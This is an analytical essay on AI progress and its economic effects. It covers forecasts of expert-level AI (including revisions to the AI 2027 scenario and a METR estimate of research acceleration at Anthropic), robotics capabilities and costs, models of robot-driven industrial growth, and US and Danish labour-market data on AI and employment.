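| Forecast made in | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is 2031 | |
| July 2025 | Lifland's median for TED-AI is 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | Lifland's median for TED-AI is 2035 | Early results from a new model |
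| April 2026 | Medians for Automated Coder move from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | New methods based on speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project also moved its median forecasts for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. The revisions are large compared with the time reform takes. A government that planned around Lifland's November 2025 median would have expected about nine years before AI matched experts at desk work, but a year later Lifland's group thought that government might have little more than a year left.

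The group has also checked its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues did not mean it as a firm prediction. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

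Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by the end of 2025, progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as expected. For example, the best score on a standard programming test by mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the 85% they had predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while the speed-up in AI research was behind it. At 65% of the expected pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would become about 32, so the events it set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Later data raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which would move the start to about August 2027.

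In November 2026, one measure of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research moved ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

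Mainly because of METR's assessment, they now expect AI to outdo the best human research teams in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Several of their methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but these methods aren't independent, because many use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

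### From automated coding to economic redundancy

An Automated Coder would leave most of the economy as dependent on people as before. To make human work unnecessary, AI would also have to take over research, and it would have to both match experts in every other field and replace them in practice. Robots would have to do the physical work.

AI could move quickly from automating coding to automating research, because better AI can help build better AI. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected about a year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. Adding these estimates to the simple model's date of May 2028 would put superintelligence in 2029 or 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further.

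However, coding is only part of research. Suppose it takes 60% of the time in a project and AI makes it 20 times as fast. The coding then takes 3% of the original time and everything else still takes 40%, so the whole project goes only 2.3 times as fast. For research to go much faster, AI would also have to choose good experiments, and there would have to be enough computers to run them. METR (2026) found Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

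Davidson (2026) similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* that better AI clearly supplies more research labour, but that this labour speeds up progress only if experiments can keep up. Research at Anthropic has already roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which counts against the view that such a shortage would prevent almost any acceleration. A shortage could still slow research later.

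Automation of other expert work is less certain than automation of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's assessment is evidence only about AI research. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate its own development, but think it will still lack the data to learn other jobs. Programmers can find out within minutes whether a program passes its tests, but a company may take years to learn whether a reorganisation was wise. Tadepalli also suspects that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra computing power for experiments rather than from AI.

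Even TED-AI could not do most people's whole job. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the newest AI almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A nurse, for example, also has to turn patients over. But TED-AI could still weaken citizens' leverage by replacing government officials while hospitals and building sites still need millions of people.

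### Why a success rate is a poor guide to timing

It is tempting to extend the Remote Labor Index until it reaches 100%. Its best score rose by 13.3 percentage points in about nine months, but two results can't show what shape the rest of the curve will have:

| Assumption about future progress | Projected result |
|---|---|
| The score rises by the same number of points each month | 100% in spring 2031 |
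| The score keeps multiplying at the same rate | 100% in spring 2027 |
| The odds of success keep multiplying at the same rate | 50% in early 2027, 90% around the end of 2027, 99% in late 2028 |

The last assumption gives an S-shaped curve, which is common when a score can't exceed 100%. But progress could stall at 40% if the remaining projects needed abilities that current training doesn't improve. The index also contains only self-contained projects, so it leaves out work that depends on knowing colleagues or negotiating with a client.

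The labour that AI saves isn't proportional to its score either. Suppose a freelancer takes 25 hours to do a project and three hours to check the AI's attempt, and has to start again if it fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first would raise the average to 27.4 hours. At 15.8% the average would be 24 hours, only 4% less than without AI, but at 90% it would be 5.5 hours. A rise from 2.5% to 15.8% could therefore have almost no effect on employment, while a later rise could eliminate most of the work.

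Even at a score of 90%, people would still be needed if the rest of the economy couldn't manage without the remaining 10%, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

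## How quickly robots could take over physical work

A company can copy software that does an accountant's job onto any spare computer, but to replace bricklayers it has to build a robot for each one and keep them all charged and repaired. Robots are also harder to train, because there is no record of hand movements comparable to the existing text that language models learned from. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household tasks explains that somebody has to steer a robot through a task hundreds of times before it can do it alone.

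The economy could therefore need people for physical work long after it stops needing them for desk work. Builders and nurses would keep the power to strike, and governments would still rely on soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order.

The gap could also be short. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require it to understand space and movement. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later began using them for surgery. Machines have therefore been physically capable of some skilled work for decades, as long as a person controlled them. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, concludes that the missing part is a good enough controller.

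Recent progress gives this view some support. The designer of the household tasks thought inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. Robots passed the test within months using only cameras, and he now says he "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

### What robots can do now

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Parada calls it the company's most capable model of this kind (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts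 the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line moved.

How much the 4% failure rate matters depends on what counts as a success. If the figure applies to single brackets, all 20 brackets in a container would be right only 44% of the time. But a factory might not need a better robot to cut staff. A robot that moved 100 brackets an hour would make four mistakes, and if each took two minutes to fix, one person could look after seven robots.

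Sorting brackets is also a narrow job that the robot could practise. According to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, the robot's maker, said that a few weeks of extra training improved the results significantly and that the results fell only slightly on the real line. In other tests reported in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the same model closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. Success can vary just as much between tasks that look almost identical. The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

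General-purpose language models can now control robots too. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

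Forty of those successes came from four tasks: walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded 21 times out of 60. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts, all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. A simulation also leaves out worn gears and people who get in the way.

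Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. The robotics company XDOF tests AI on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model spread out a T-shirt, which earlier systems had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks and finds a similar jump. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Three months is a short period from which to project a trend, however, and Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real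 robots remain unsolved. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the slowness partly to the time language models spend reasoning between commands and their dependence on an internet connection.

Playground calculates that if the recent pace continued, within a year the best system would be able to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, for about $12 each. At $30 an hour, $12 pays for 24 minutes of a person's work, so the robot would still cost more than a worker for a task that takes a person five minutes.

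Driverless taxis have far more real-world experience than humanoids. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in November 2026. The company analysed over 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating in cities.

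Waymo's cars share their software, so if one makes a mistake, the others may have the same fault, and a regulator has good reason to stop the whole fleet. A human driver who made that mistake might lose only their own licence. Makers of any robots that share software could add thousands of machines in a year and then have to withdraw them all in an afternoon. Driving is also easier than most physical jobs, because a taxi has to avoid objects rather than handle them.

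### How many robots there are, and what they cost

Robot makers say more about their plans than about robots already at work. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Tesla says it has begun producing its Optimus humanoid on a former car line in California. Agility Robotics, another American company, says it has more than $300 million in committed orders from customers including Amazon. If its robots cost $30,000 each and the orders covered nothing else, they would amount to about 10,000 machines over several years. Alexander judges that humanoids are "mostly still performing", and that most of the automation now changing company payrolls uses wheels, mechanical arms or software.

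Small robots are already cheap. Binder puts the Chinese company Unitree's child-sized G1 at around $13,500 and says Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for the full-size Optimus. He calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker on $30 an hour, and ran day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. His estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and supervision, and assumes the robot works as fast as a person. At a quarter of that speed, it would pay for itself in about six months, which would still be an excellent investment. If robots could do the work reliably, their price would not delay their adoption for long.

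### From 100,000 robots to a billion

A billion robots working around the clock would put in as many hours as about four billion people on 40-hour weeks, which is more than the world's whole workforce. At a quarter of human speed, they would do the work of about one billion people. If the stock grows from N₀ to N and doubles every d years, then

years needed = d × log₂(N/N₀)

Suppose there are 100,000 general-purpose robots today, a round number for illustration. The table shows how much difference a more accurate count would make.

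| Robots at the start | Doublings to reach a billion | Stock doubles every year | Every two years | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16.6 | 17 years | 33 years | 66 years |
| 100,000 | 13.3 | 13 years | 27 years | 53 years |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |

A tenfold error in the starting number of robots changes the result by only 3.3 doublings, so the doubling time matters much more. The doubling time is also unlikely to stay constant. A new industry can grow very fast while it is small because it can take over existing factories and suppliers, but the last doubling to a billion would require 500 million new robots.

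The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year. If robot production reached that rate and then stopped growing, it would take another 11 years to build a billion robots. At $20,000 each, they would cost $1.8 trillion a year, or between 1% and 2% of world output, which would be affordable even if the economy grew no faster than it does now. But if each robot wore out after ten years, there would never be more than 900 million in use.

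A government could replace its soldiers and police with far fewer machines than it would take to replace workers in general. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and at least 700,000 police officers, so replacing them one for one would take about two million robots. A stock of 100,000 robots would reach that number in a little over four years if it doubled every year, though the government would have to get all of them. Robots can't yet do most police work, which involves entering homes and handling people without injuring them. Intimidating a crowd is easier, and armed drones don't need hands. A shortage of robots would therefore protect citizens from an automated police force for much less time than it would protect jobs in general.

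Care work is likely to take longer to automate. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes an article by Samuel Greengard about Japanese care homes that tried robots for several weeks. Staff found they had to look after the robots as well as the patients, and usually stopped using the machines within days. Better robots may solve this, but they will have to be more reliable with patients than with plates, because a robot that dropped even one patient in 25 would be unusable.

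Building sites are hard for robots too, because every site is different and changes daily. But builders may have more political leverage than carers, because robot makers need new factories and power stations. Binder argues that a machine economy could grow at full speed even if AI can't replace doctors or babysitters. A strike by carers would cause great suffering in such an economy, but it wouldn't stop the factories.

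### Whether robots could build robots

Today, a company that doubled its factories would struggle to staff them. If robots could do all the work in mines, factories and building sites, they could also make more robots, and industry could grow without waiting for more people. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages of this change. They expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that build more robot factories would follow, doubling about once a year. In the last stage, extremely small machines would build things atom by atom. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would set.

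Binder tests the yearly figure with data on American industry from 2017. Government tables show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium, and how much machinery and building space each one uses. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand by making more of everything it needs. A single-product version shows the main idea:

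yearly growth = s × (y/K)

K is the value of all the machines, y is the value of what they produce in a year minus the cost of materials and repairs, and s is the share of y that goes into new machines. Suppose K is 100 and y is 80. If all of y goes into new machines, K grows by 80% a year and doubles in 14 months. If only a quarter does, K grows by 20% a year and takes almost four years to double.

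With the full tables, Binder finds a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years if construction delays are included. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. The slowness of today's robots is therefore a weaker objection than it seems, provided robots can eventually do every job.

Consumption is a more serious limit. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and he expects competition between countries to keep reinvestment high. Consumption helps explain why the stock of machinery in Korinek and Suh's model grows by only 18% a year, doubling about every four years. Citizens who have just lost their jobs may well vote to consume more and reinvest less.

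A dictatorship could ignore people harmed by industrial growth. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in expanding industry, and even win the industrial race after losing the race to build the best AI. This rivalry would push democracies to let industry grow at the expense of their own voters, because in the economy Binder describes, a country with a two-year lead would produce about four times as much as its rival.

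Limited electricity supply could also slow growth. In Binder's model of the build-out, generation doubles about four years after AI becomes able to do all cognitive work, and doubles again two years later. Recent efforts to supply data centres have been much slower. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reports that some housing developers in West London were told they might have to wait until 2037 for a grid connection. In Virginia, demand could double within ten years, and meeting even half of it would be difficult, according to a forecast for the state legislature. Robots could build power lines faster than people do, but they couldn't shorten planning inquiries or make landowners sell.

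Binder accepts that regulation would cause delays, but he doubts it could stop the growth everywhere, since any country that allowed the robots would become much richer. He may be right about the world as a whole, but a delay of five or ten years could give the citizens of one democracy the time they need to finish a reform.

He also answers the objection that some physical jobs will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. This is a good argument about growth if the displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs. But as in Korinek and Suh's model, such an economy would stop completely if everyone refused to work.

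All these growth rates depend on AI that can do everything people do at a desk and can also control a robot body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Greengard quotes, rejects the second part, saying that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, and they couldn't control humanoids without a separate, pre-trained controller. The newer results from Artificial Analysis and XDOF weaken Brooks's objection considerably, though robots still aren't doing people's laundry.

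Even with such an AI, the start would be slow. Few factories could make robots at first, and machine tools for new factories would be scarce. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions. If the number of robots grew from 100,000 to 30 million in five years, it would have to double five more times to reach a billion. That would take 5 years at Binder's fastest rate, 10 at one doubling every two years and 20 at Korinek and Suh's rate. Including the first five years, the total would be 10 to 25 years after AI masters desk work.

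### When AI directs human hands

Until there are enough robots, companies could use AI to make human workers more productive. A builder might wear a camera and an earpiece while AI plans the job, checks the measurements and explains the next step. Companies could do this as soon as AI is good enough, without waiting for new robot factories.

These workers could be in great demand. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for construction workers and machinery, and thinks more people might crowd into factories while the boom lasts. Together, the workers would have enormous power because nobody could build robots without them. A strike at the factories that make robot motors, for example, could delay the whole expansion.

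Each worker could be easier to replace, however, because AI would supply more of the skill. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI advice raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. The least experienced agents improved most, while the best gained little. If AI did the same for electricians, an employer could respond to a strike by hiring people with a few weeks' training. Suppose a country has 300,000 electricians, and AI guidance enables another three million people to do most of their work. The electricians could then stop the work only by persuading many of those people to join the strike.

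The comparison has limits, since the support agents worked with words. AI can explain in a minute how to plaster a wall, but most people need months of practice to do it well. Manual skill would probably keep its value longer than knowledge of the building code. Licensing would also protect some trades for as long as governments required it.

An employer that directs every movement through a camera can also see who talks to whom and who has started working slowly. That would make strike organisers easier to identify. A law against using these recordings to monitor union activity would hardly reduce employers' output, so workers might win it while companies were short of staff.

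Companies can also use the recordings to train robots, which learn from demonstrations. Millions of workers with cameras would supply far more demonstrations than a laboratory could, and would in effect be training their replacements. They could demand payment or political concessions before agreeing to be filmed, but a company needs only enough recordings to teach the robot. If one group of plumbers refused, the company could get recordings from another group, perhaps in another country.

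Workers would therefore have their best chance to bargain early in the boom, when companies badly needed them and had few recordings or robots. They might feel little urgency then, because jobs would be plentiful and wages could be rising.

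## What labour-market data show so far

Falling demand for human work should show up early in the United States, where companies adopted AI quickly and the government publishes employment figures every month. So far, hiring has been slow, but there has been no mass loss of jobs. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Unemployment still fell slightly, to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. About 59.3% of adults had a job (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026).

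AI is only one possible reason for the weak hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links it to high interest rates and inflation. The economist Carl Weinberg, whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers have run out of people to hire. The labour force shrank by 1 million in a year, which could reflect retirement and lower immigration as well as people giving up looking for work.

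*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that office work has lost about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while other kinds of work have gained 4.4 million. It also cites an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer office jobs than it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers who made the estimate think employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off, but they warn that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

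### Output, productivity and the labour share

The US economy is growing fast while employment hardly changes. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Machines may be doing more of the work, but some of that growth comes from building AI rather than using it, since a new data centre adds to output even if its computers never replace any workers.

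Productivity is a better test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had grown 2.1% over the previous year, at the low end of growth rates from the past two years, so AI hasn't yet caused a visible acceleration. A jump wouldn't prove much by itself, since productivity can also rise when companies give their existing staff more work.

US workers' pay and benefits fell to a record low of 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half. Estimates that include self-employed people's earnings are higher.

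The share falls when pay grows more slowly than prices and productivity combined:

change in labour share ≈ pay growth − inflation − productivity growth

Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year to November, while prices rose by 3.7% and productivity by 2.1%. Together, these figures imply that labour's share of income fell by 2.8%, which would take about 1.4 percentage points off a share of 50%. This estimate is approximate because the figures cover slightly different periods and hourly pay leaves out benefits. Inflation contributes more to the fall than productivity does, and pay often lags behind prices for reasons unrelated to AI. The share has also been falling, with interruptions, since about 1970. AI may be adding to the decline, but a fall below 50% is weak evidence that the economy needs people less.

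### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, then divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall compared with what equal growth would have produced is

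1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. By the study's newer method, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% about a year later. The 13% reported in the first version of the study, in August 2025, cannot be compared directly with these figures because that calculation adjusted for changes at each employer.

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them losing or leaving their jobs. Using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to the AI. It did not fall in the same way where people mainly use AI to help them work. Interest rates can't easily explain that pattern, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology companies.

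Education is a more serious alternative explanation, because companies might want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The relative fall is 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. It is 8 points after also adjusting for interest rates and remote work, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

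However, adjusting for education could hide part of AI's effect. Language models have plenty of the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a job, so AI may hurt graduates precisely because of their education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. They describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI is the cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

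Research on new graduates is also divided. A US Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result.

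Both findings could be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is employed but earns less. Losses in the most exposed subjects could also be too small to show up among graduates as a whole.

### Whether the companies using AI are the ones cutting back

If AI is reducing the hiring of young people, the reduction should be larger at companies that use it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this in Denmark, where they could link surveys to government records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. They then compared users of AI with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release:

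effect of AI = change among users − change among non-users

Chatbot users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, so comparing the two groups' pay in 2024 would have attributed an older difference to AI. Comparing how their earnings and hours changed over time showed no effect, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

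Early-career employment fell in Denmark, as it did in America. Early-career workers' share of jobs in the exposed occupations dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the data rule out a fall due to AI of more than a third of a point at those workplaces. Companies' adoption of AI can therefore explain at most 0.14 points of the overall decline (43% of a third of a point), which is less than a quarter of it.

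This is the best evidence against blaming AI for young people's difficulties, but it has two limits. The records end in December 2024, before AI could do many long tasks by itself. The method also misses effects on companies that don't use AI. For example, an advertising agency without AI might stop hiring because a rival with AI has taken its clients, or because its owner expects software to be able to do the job a year from now. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects are small, partly because almost all non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings. But their survey sampled people who had jobs in these occupations, so it would have missed anyone companies had decided not to hire.

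Workers' tasks changed even though their pay and hours did not. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, and 85% of all users spent at least some of the time they saved on other work. Staff could therefore become less essential without any change in the payroll. For example, if AI did a team's urgent work and people moved on to projects that could wait, a strike would do less immediate damage.

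Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for larger disruption across the whole economy by tracking the occupational mix, which is the share of workers in each occupation. If programmers fell from 4% of the workforce to 3% and nurses rose from 4% to 5%, for example, the mix would have shifted by one percentage point. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they report that the mix changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than when computers and the internet arrived, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady, and unemployed people were not increasingly coming from such jobs.

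An update on 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale and Stanford results are compatible. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the Stanford sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers would remove about six jobs in every thousand in the whole sample. The Yale researchers accept that their method could miss a small effect, though they say it would detect a large one.

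### How quickly AI is spreading

AI may have had little effect on jobs because employers haven't yet put it to much use. Only 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus. In the Danish survey, about 7% of workers used chatbots daily where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with 28% where employers encouraged their use and provided both the software and training.

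*The AI and labor landscape 2026*, a report from the data company S&P Global, found that only 22% of companies' AI projects aim to run without human intervention (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026). Of the projects companies had started in the past year, 37% were in use and delivering value.

Companies do report some job losses. In a survey from late 2025, the proportion of companies that had cut staff because of AI was five percentage points higher than the proportion that had added staff. A year earlier the two were equal. These figures are proportions of companies, so they don't show how many people were affected. De Lima and colleagues also found that 994 of the 1,200 large companies in a global share index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year before. They conclude that AI can't be the only reason.

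Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Karger and colleagues cite this study as a reason to expect slow economic effects from AI. But the average includes poor countries and nineteenth-century inventions, and newer technologies arrived sooner. It also measures how long a technology takes to reach a country. Chatbots did that almost immediately, but companies take longer to reorganise around AI.

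In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and changing companies and laws so that people can rely on it. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because the last step depends on how fast people and institutions can change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from it, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

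The Yale researchers think their data fit this account better than predictions of a rapid takeoff. Critics reply that AI needs far less preparation than electricity did. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project point to doctors and lawyers who use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. The Danish survey supports this point, since about 40% of workers at workplaces that offered no encouragement, software or training had used a chatbot for work.

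That is evidence of quick adoption by individuals, but a worker who uses a chatbot to draft emails still has a job. An employer that wants to replace the worker has to give software access to its records, decide who is liable for mistakes and persuade customers to accept the change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for these steps. It is unclear, though, whether much better AI could do most of the reorganising itself. Unlike electricity, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent might be able to learn a company's procedures much as a new employee does.

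Surveys of workers could also miss automation, the kind of AI use that matters most for jobs. Brookings reports that 77% of the tasks Anthropic's business customers gave Claude through their own software were meant to be automated. In ordinary chats, by contrast, about half of the use was to help someone with their work. If a company's software uses AI to process invoices overnight, no employee will report using AI to do it. The share of workers using AI daily could stop rising because AI had replaced some of the people who used it.

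Jobs can disappear quickly once a technology has spread. Photographic processing jobs halved between 2010 and 2015, a loss of about 13% a year, after digital cameras had already taken over. Anyone judging the technology by employment alone would have noticed its effect only when the jobs were already disappearing. Job losses that start slowly can therefore speed up later, although one small occupation can't show how a whole economy would behave.

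### Whether these data could give warning in time

Research on AI and jobs can take much longer to appear than monthly employment figures. The Stanford study came out two months after its data ended, and the Danish study 15 months after. Karger and colleagues say AI is spreading faster than standard data collection can capture. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shortens the delay by updating the payroll results every month, but people still have to agree on what is causing those results.

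Early job figures are also unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated October 2026's gain at 165,000 jobs in *The Employment Situation* (2026). In the same release, it raised the figures for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). A month later, the bureau cut September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's to 144,000. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reported that economists found the November report confusing and hard to reconcile with other evidence.

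If AI eliminated 30,000 American jobs a month, revisions of this size could easily hide the losses. After a year they would total 360,000, or about 0.2% of all jobs, and economists could still attribute them to interest rates. The losses might not show up in the unemployment rate at all if the people affected stopped looking for work. Employment and unemployment both fell in November.

Employment can rise while AI gets better at a job. The Yale researchers note that radiologists are busier and better paid than ever, although AI can outperform doctors at some of their work. Investment in AI also creates jobs, and Rainey attributes some of November's 13,000 new manufacturing jobs to it. Such jobs could keep total employment high until companies have built most of the data centres and robots they want.

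A simple calculation shows how little warning a rapid decline might give. Suppose the share of work for which employers no longer need people doubles every d years. Suppose also that it becomes noticeable at 5% and that workers have lost most of their leverage by 80%. The warning time is then

d × log₂(80/5) − delay = 4d − delay

If researchers need a year to publish the evidence and convince people, a doubling time of two years would leave seven years to act. A doubling time of one year would leave three years, and a doubling time of six months would leave one year. Adoption would probably slow towards the end, which would leave more time. But if AI suddenly became reliable enough to do whole jobs, the share could jump past 5% before anyone published a figure.

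Some series should move well before total employment:

| Series, in likely order of movement | Why it would move then | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
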